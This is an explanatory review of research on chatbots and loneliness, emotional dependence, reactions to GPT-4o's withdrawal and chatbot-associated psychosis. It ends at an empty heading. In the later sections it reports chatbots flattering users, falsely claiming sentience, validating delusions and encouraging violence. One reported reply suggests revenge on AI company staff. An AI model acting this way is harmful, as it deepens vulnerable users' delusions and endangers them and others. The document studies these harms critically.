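Talking to a chatbot often makes people feel better straight away. In one set of experiments, it relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. But the relief doesn't seem to build up. After two or three weeks of daily conversations, people in two trials were about as lonely as people who had kept a journal or played word games instead. The heaviest users tend to be lonelier and more dependent than other users, but nobody has established how much of that the chatbots cause.

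### How researchers measure loneliness and dependence

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company or closeness. Most of the researchers measured it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire with items such as "I am no longer close to anyone". The full version has 20 items, and shorter ones have eight or three. Researchers also need to measure time spent with other people, because a person can have less company and still feel less lonely. For example, a man who stops seeing his friends and talks to ChatGPT instead may feel better for a while, and researchers who asked only about loneliness would count this as a success.

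Studies also usually measure dependence with questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two scales from 1 to 5. The emotional dependence scale covers how upset people get without the chatbot and how much they feel they need it. The problematic use scale covers excessive or compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life. A programmer who can't stop asking ChatGPT questions at dinner might score high on problematic use and low on emotional dependence.

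Some researchers look at behaviour instead. At the end of their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took up the participants' own time, and 44% did so. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one. Part of the 44% is probably politeness, since people also say "please" to chatbots, but politeness alone wouldn't explain the increase. (The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

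In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chat histories donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding histories that were purely role play. They looked for signs of overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories, though some harm, such as a friendship that lapses, would never appear in a transcript. OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance can't be compared with these figures because it uses a different definition and covers a different product.

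### How long the relief lasts

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues had people rate their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A later review by De Freitas, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as the person did, and better than YouTube. It seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. When people used the chatbot daily for a week, each session helped, but the benefits did not accumulate.

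De Freitas and his colleagues also found that a chatbot designed as a companion relieved loneliness more than one designed as a task assistant. The results may therefore overstate how much ChatGPT relieves loneliness when people use it with its default settings, though many users ask it to behave more like a friend.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness over a longer period. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had registered their plan in advance (Li, 2025,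 *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*), which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that on day 15, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely than before. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, was no better for loneliness than writing in a journal, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam. The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

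Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But students were more likely to show care in return when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks this may explain the result, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Researchers would have to compare students who gave and received support with students who only received it, all of them talking to people.

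De Freitas points to other possible explanations. The paired students had already met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. He also suggests that a human partner may introduce the student to other people. A student who has texted someone for two weeks may look forward to having lunch with them, and that prospect alone could relieve loneliness. If so, the human partner's advantage was real but did not come only from the conversations.

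The trial is less useful for deciding what a lonely person should do in everyday life, because the researchers supplied the stranger whom participants texted. Someone who has moved to a new town can open ChatGPT in seconds but would have to find a person willing to text. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, also says that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might help more isolated people more, such as some elderly adults.

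A trial of the companion app Replika had a similar result. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika's makers built it for friendship, so this result gives little reason to expect that three weeks of ChatGPT would relieve loneliness, or that it would make most people lonelier. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects either way.

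Kirk and colleagues had a much larger sample and found no lasting benefit from a warm chatbot compared with a cold one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British politics. After a month, the emotional group had worse emotional health than the politics group by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. In a comparison that was not randomised, the politics group had improved relative to people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the emotional group had stayed about the same. The emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, and people who had them may only have missed a benefit of the political ones.

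### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial of ChatGPT's effects on loneliness. They asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation, making nine groups. Some people could talk about anything. Others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

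The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so only the comparisons between the nine groups are experimental. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups. People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could talk about anything. The differences in loneliness were well under a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

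These differences appeared after the researchers adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, and the adjustment may have created some of them. People talked for longer by voice (5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one) than by text (4.4 minutes). Six minutes a day was therefore typical for voice users, but a text user who spent that long was keener than most. If keen users also tend to be lonelier, comparing people who spent the same amount of time will make text look worse than voice, even if the mode makes no difference.

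The abstract of the later version, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead states that "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". The title also changed from "Chatbot Use" to "Extended Chatbot Use", and the subtitle no longer includes the word "Randomized". Claims that this trial shows voice protects people from loneliness rely on the earlier version.

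Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more did worse. In the first version, they ended up lonelier and more dependent, had more problematic use, and socialised less. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, so the result isn't simply due to heavy users being lonelier from the beginning. But that adjustment doesn't account for what happened during the month. A woman whose relationship ends in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and she may talk to ChatGPT more in the meantime. In the data, it would look as though the extra conversations had made her lonelier.

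Researchers took the starting scores for dependence after participants had already used the chatbot for a week, so those scores would include any attachment formed in the first few days. Most participants were not very attached at that stage, and emotional dependence averaged 1.45 out of 5.

Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for loneliness than not using it. According to the first version, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

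### Whether the loneliness or the chatbot comes first

Heavy users are lonelier, possibly because chatbots isolate people, because isolated people seek out chatbots, or because both happen and reinforce each other. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the kinds of study in the table could.

| Explanation | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots isolate people | Randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use it for different lengths of time, and follow them for months | Trials of two and three weeks found no overall rise in loneliness |
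| Isolated people seek out chatbots | Survey the same people repeatedly to see whether loneliness comes before heavier use | A year-long study found that it did, on one of its two measures |
| Both | Repeated surveys that test each direction, together with a long trial | The same study found some support for each direction, but on different measures |

In the year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of how socially connected people felt, those who felt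 less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

Neither measure by itself shows a vicious circle. A year of chatbot use may make people feel more isolated from day to day without changing their sense of connection, which is more stable. Or the single-question result may be a fluke, since answers to one question vary more from one survey to the next. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggested "a negative feedback loop", but he avoided calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

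In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later, to study how chatbots might make people feel worse. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots replacing human company.

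But Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with well-being. A user who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI for comfort, and the data would look much the same.

The abstract also overstates the role of human contact, which it says mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, in-person contact explained −0.02 of the link and left −0.06 unexplained, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the total. The unexplained part was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. The total is also small, since someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower.

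Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and the heaviest chatbot users were among the least likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but this can't replace the missing answers. Character.AI users may also differ from people who use ChatGPT for company, since many of them go there for fictional characters.

### How a chatbot could bring relief now and loneliness later

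A chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term and still increase isolation in the long term if it takes the place of people. Suppose a conversation with ChatGPT cheers up a lonely man for an hour. He is better off if he would otherwise have watched television alone. If he would have phoned his brother instead, he gets about the same relief tonight, but the brothers know a little less about each other's lives, and his brother may be slower to call next time. An experiment that measures his loneliness after 15 minutes gives the same result in both cases.

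Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", which feels good at the time but may not nourish people as human relationships do. Loneliness can also be useful, because it pushes people to look for company. A chatbot that eases the feeling every evening could remove that push while leaving them without company.

If this argument is right, the same chatbot could help some people and harm others, depending on what it replaces. A housebound widow with no visitors has little company to lose, while a teenager who is nervous about making friends has much more to lose, because they might have spent those evenings practising with other people. Researchers have not tested this properly, since the trials mostly recruited students or ordinary adults and none assigned very isolated people to months with or without a chatbot.

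People may also keep returning to a chatbot after they have begun to enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less. Random changes would produce a similar figure, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each feeling rose or fell, and about a quarter would land in each. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed personal subjects, it was about one extra person in every 11. The pattern is a sign of how dependence might begin, but it isn't enough to diagnose dependence.

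### How emotional support can begin by accident

Many people may come to rely on a chatbot without ever deciding to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often grows out of ordinary tasks, much as coworkers become friends by working together. For example, a woman asks ChatGPT to make an angry email to a colleague more polite. While explaining the background, she mentions how upset she is, and ChatGPT's reply is kinder than she expected. The next time she is upset, she thinks of ChatGPT sooner and perhaps takes longer to think of her friends.

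Shi and colleagues call this "path dependence", meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. A chatbot is always available, while friends may be asleep, busy or in a bad mood. Someone who gets used to instant sympathy may find it harder to go back to people. The argument matters particularly for general-purpose chatbots because, unlike Replika users, people may start using them for practical tasks such as fixing an email and only later turn to them for sympathy.

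Their main evidence comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which participants said at the beginning and end whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues. In the group given personal prompts, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that could talk about anything, preference for a person fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the group given impersonal prompts.

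Fang and colleagues assigned the conversation types at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than their finding about heavy users. It supports the idea that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again. It doesn't support the other half of the argument, that the habit starts by accident, because the researchers told the personal group what to discuss. The group given impersonal prompts had the conversations most like ordinary tasks, and their preferences barely changed. The group that could talk about anything is perhaps closest to real life, but the preference figures don't show how many of them went from discussing tasks to discussing feelings.

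Shi and colleagues base their account of how AI companionship begins by accident partly on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. But everyone in that community ended up interested in AI companions, so the analysis leaves out the presumably millions of people who complained to ChatGPT about a colleague while writing an email and took it no further. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support, since people who used Character.AI more intensively at first were using it more for companionship and telling it more about themselves a year later. However, their participants had all chosen a service for talking to characters, so few of them can have started by accident while doing office work.

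Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a change in stated preference may also not change what people do. Such a change is not necessarily harmful, either. Someone who had never talked to a chatbot about a personal problem might discover that it helps with some problems and keep confiding in friends about the rest. But confiding in people is one of the ways friendships deepen, so a person who does less of it may have fewer close friends to turn to in a few years.

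Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots should tell users when a conversation has shifted from a task to emotional support. This would be easy to do, but it might annoy people the way a generic crisis message does. They also want to limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to attachment.

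### How users reacted when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

The clearest evidence that some people had become attached to ChatGPT came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI seems not to have expected much grief, since it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

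Many users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with a new model. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that a student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" and called the old model a friend of the heart. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

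The dispute continued in late September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who had kept GPT-4o for comfort might therefore get replies from a different model just when they were upset. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

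Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Others objected to losing the choice, including one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, at a time when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. People also write dramatically when they want a company to change its mind. The 27% is a share of protest posts, so it doesn't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model. Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but these also came only from people who used the hashtag.

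*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of what users had lost. This is probably true of some users, but it is too simple. One person in Lai's study had a practical complaint because they had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Wu also found that users questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

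De Freitas and his colleagues compared the reaction with an earlier one to the removal of erotic role play from the Replika app. They analysed Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes led to more negative posts, but Replika users showed more sadness, wrote more about having lost their companion and used more language suggesting poor mental health. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as something like a partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. In a separate survey, ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about, including strangers, while Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The typical ChatGPT user therefore seems much less attached than the typical Replika user, which is consistent with the #Keep4o protesters being a small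 minority.

Distress at losing a chatbot is part of the definition of emotional dependence, so some of these users probably were dependent. But grief alone doesn't show that the attachment was bad for them. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet, and few people would take grief for a pet as evidence that the owner should never have had one. It would be more worrying if GPT-4o had replaced users' friends, but posts on X rarely show whether it had.

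The withdrawal of GPT-4o did hurt people, however. A company can remove or change a chatbot for everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular user, and human friendship doesn't carry this risk in the same form. But OpenAI said GPT-5 led to less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o, which was a reason to move people to the new model. Keeping the old one would have spared its most attached users a loss, but it might also have let their attachment grow.

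Giving users more notice before withdrawing a model might be kinder. Users had almost no time to prepare in August 2025, but in February 2026 they had two weeks to say goodbye, save their conversations or get used to another model. Wu's posts cover both events, but to find out whether the notice helped, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after each one, including those who never posted about it.

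## Whether chatbots cause psychiatric crises or only accompany them

Chat logs and medical records contain good evidence that chatbots have encouraged the delusions of people who were losing touch with reality, but they can't show whether those people would have become ill anyway. Several psychiatrists who study the cases think chatbots can make psychosis worse, especially in its early stages, but doubt that they often cause it in people who were not already vulnerable.

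### What people mean by chatbot psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main symptoms include delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, and hallucinations, such as hearing voices. "Chatbot psychosis" (or "AI psychosis") is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Mania is a state of extreme energy and elevated mood that can include delusions.

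Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, hypothesized in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he did not report any cases. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, he reasoned that the conversations seem real while few people understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoia. Chatbot users and especially their relatives then began writing to him about their experiences, and in 2025 he called on psychiatrists to publish case reports (Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*). The label became popular that summer, after a series of news stories.

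In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) write that most reported cases begin with ordinary use and move gradually towards stranger subjects. The person may come to believe that they are having a spiritual awakening, that the chatbot is conscious or even a god, or that it loves them. Delusions of grandeur are more common than paranoid ones. Hallucinations and disorganised speech, which are typical of schizophrenia, are rare in these reports, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

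Au Yeung and colleagues also consider whether psychosis linked to chatbot use should be a separate diagnosis. A formal diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help researchers count cases by the same definition. But existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already cover these patients, and a name like "AI-induced psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established. Doctors can ask about chatbot use without a new diagnosis, just as they already ask about alcohol and drugs.

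### Four explanations

The explanations differ mainly in what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Explanation | What the chatbot does | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| New cause | Makes someone psychotic who had no particular vulnerability | The person would have stayed well |
| Trigger | Sets off an episode in someone vulnerable, for example because of their genes | The person might have stayed well, or become ill later |
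| Amplifier | Worsens an illness that already exists or is developing | The person would have been ill, but less severely |
| New theme | Gives the delusion its subject | The person would have been equally ill, with a delusion about something else |

History supports the idea that chatbots give delusions a new theme. People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who also worked on the review by Diel and colleagues, points out that people often have delusions about television, yet nobody reasonably blames television for psychosis. But he adds that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, whereas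 a chatbot really does talk to its users (Harvard University's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026)).

Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom of a psychiatric episode. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. Sarma suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that some people may similarly use chatbots more, and tell them about their delusions, because an episode has begun.

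*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case that fits the amplifier explanation better. A 19-year-old believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have made his treatment less effective, but his illness had started before this heavy use.

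A trigger is harder to identify. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability combines with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Diel and colleagues discuss the possibility that a product available all night increases the risk of psychosis because people sleep less and spend less time with others. If so, the chatbot's words may not be the main problem, and a more honest chatbot would help only if people also spent less time with it.

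It is hardest to show that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who wasn't already vulnerable to it. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported on a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. But everyone who develops schizophrenia has a first episode, so the lack of a history doesn't rule out a hidden vulnerability. A single case can also have several plausible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania, whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The drugs could have caused his illness while the chatbot made it harder to treat.

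Torous and his colleagues sort cases by the chatbot's role. A "catalyst" brings on psychosis in someone with no history of it, whether it causes the psychosis or only triggers it. Torous considers true catalysts very rare. An "amplifier" worsens an existing illness, an "object" is what the delusion is about, and a "co-author" helps the user develop a risky plan over time. Their example of a co-author is a chatbot on the companion app Replika that encouraged a British teenager before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. That case predates ChatGPT.

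### The Danish records

The first study of these problems in a large psychiatric service came from Denmark. Østergaard, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated in one region between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, read them, and judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health.

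Worsened delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The rest included small numbers of patients with mania, obsessions or compulsions, anxiety and depression.

The records also described 32 patients who had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 had used one for practical tasks. More patients had constructive or practical uses than potentially harmful ones, even though the notes were written by psychiatric staff, who have good reason to record problems.

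Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is about 0.07%, but this doesn't measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so they will have missed many cases, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only "Gemini" or "Replika". Many of the 54,000 had probably never used a chatbot, and ChatGPT was not released until three months into the study.

The true rate could be very different. Suppose 10,000 of the patients used chatbots. If staff recorded only one in ten cases of harm, chatbots would have harmed 380 patients, or 3.8% of users. If staff recorded every case, but the chatbot made no difference in half of them, chatbots would have harmed 19 patients, or 0.19%. The records are consistent with both rates, although the first is 20 times the second.

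The study can't prove cause either, because it doesn't show how the same patients would have done without a chatbot. The researchers also counted cases in which the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion, so some of the 38 may fit the "new theme" explanation, in which the chatbot does no extra harm.

Østergaard accepts that the study doesn't establish cause. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and advises caution for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He is probably right that many harmful cases went unrecorded, but so did many helpful ones, since patients have even less reason to mention a conversation that went well. Notes about chatbots also increased over time, partly, he says, because staff became more aware of them.

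### First episodes at an American hospital

A larger records study appeared in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI:

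- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which the researchers called "AI psychosis"
- 28 had delusions about AI, but no record of using a chatbot
- 17 had used AI in an ordinary way, for example to find recipes

The second group is good evidence that people can develop delusions about AI without ever talking to a chatbot, although some of these patients may have used one without telling their doctors.

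Within the first group, the researchers classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three, while one case fitted no category. These numbers support Torous's view that catalysts are rare, but the classifications are judgements based on doctors' notes, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the categories.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of those with ordinary use. Psychosis often develops gradually, so a chatbot can amplify symptoms that began before the patient first saw a doctor about them. This probably explains why first episodes were so common even though chatbots were catalysts in only three cases. Most of the 28 were also not new to psychiatry, since 25 had a history of taking psychiatric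 medication.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences (Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026)). This is plausible, since a chatbot will answer questions that a frightened person may not want to ask their family. But doctors ask new patients more about how their illness began, so they may be more likely to record chatbot use in a first episode.

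The study can't test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers defined "AI psychosis" as chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model's sycophancy may have contributed. But the months after its release make up more than half of the study period, and by then far more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

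Psychiatrists disagree about how often they see such patients. Torous expected to see many after reading the news, but never did. The Vanderbilt team began its study because clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Both impressions could be accurate, since 28 patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month, even at a large medical centre.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Medical notes rarely show what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many joined the study through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants.

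The researchers drew up 28 labels for things such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They could not label every message themselves, so they used a language model (a version of Gemini 3). On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those chosen by most human raters 78% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that what they had just described could become intellectual property worth billions.

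The chatbots often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

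The table shows how chatbots responded to users who expressed suicidal thoughts (69 messages) or violent thoughts about other people (82 messages). A response can count in more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

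One passage in the paper gives the share of violent messages that received encouragement as 17%, but the paper's introduction and the researchers' summary both give it as a third. The 17% is probably a mix-up with the 16.7% that received discouragement. People checked every user message in these two groups, but the language model labelled the replies, so the percentages are approximate.

The chatbots handled violence much worse than suicide, perhaps because companies had put more work into responses about suicide. When one user threatened to kill people at an AI company for destroying his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. A reply like this is dangerous whether or not a chatbot caused the user's delusion.

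### What a sample chosen for harm cannot show

The log study shows that chatbots wrote these things to people who were delusional, but not how often this happens or whether it made them ill. All 19 participants had reported harm, and every log contained signs of delusion because the researchers left out logs without them.

The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. If GPT-4o also claimed to be sentient in about 21% of its messages to heavy users who stayed well, those claims alone could not explain why these 19 people became ill and the others did not. If the figure for the healthy users were 2%, the claims would be a more plausible cause, but delusional users might have prompted them by asking the chatbot about its soul. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need logs from both groups and a record of when each person's symptoms began.

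A larger collection of reports has the same weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 reports of harm submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected, and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Raters found delusions in 55% of the reports, and in about half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Social isolation (57%) and relationship breakdown (33%) were common. The researchers treat the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it.

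Among people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure for all reports was 32%, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the lower figure may not mean that most of those affected had been healthy. The raters suspected that 45% of the reports described the start of a new mental illness, but they often disagreed about which reports these were.

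In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update around that time and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, and both changes could have contributed. But the survey's timing could also explain the pattern, because it opened in August 2025, when the news stories were fresh, and people are more likely to report something recent.

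### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI has the data that these studies lack, including conversations with people who came to no harm. In October 2025, it estimated what percentage of its users showed signs of three problems in a given week. The table converts these percentages to numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
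|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. For psychosis and mania, that total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people were affected every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

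These numbers are large, but many people would be ill without ChatGPT. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 800 million typical people would include around 2.7 million with schizophrenia, and probably more with bipolar disorder. The figure of 560,000 is small by comparison, but this can't rule out extra cases caused by ChatGPT, because many people with these illnesses are well in any given week and many who are unwell will not show it in a chat.

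It is similarly hard to tell whether 0.15% is high for suicidal planning or intent. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had the plan for one week, about 0.03% of adults would have one at any given time, and OpenAI's figure would be five times as high. If each had it for three months, the share would be 0.35%, and OpenAI's figure would be less than half of that. The comparison is also inexact because ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population and live in many countries. For attachment to a chatbot, there is no obvious population rate to use as a comparison.

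Even a higher rate among users would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, because people in distress may turn to it for help. The estimates are more useful for showing how many vulnerable people a change to the model could affect. If a new version gave harmful replies to 1% of the people with possible psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people a week.

### Why most of a good detector's flags can be wrong

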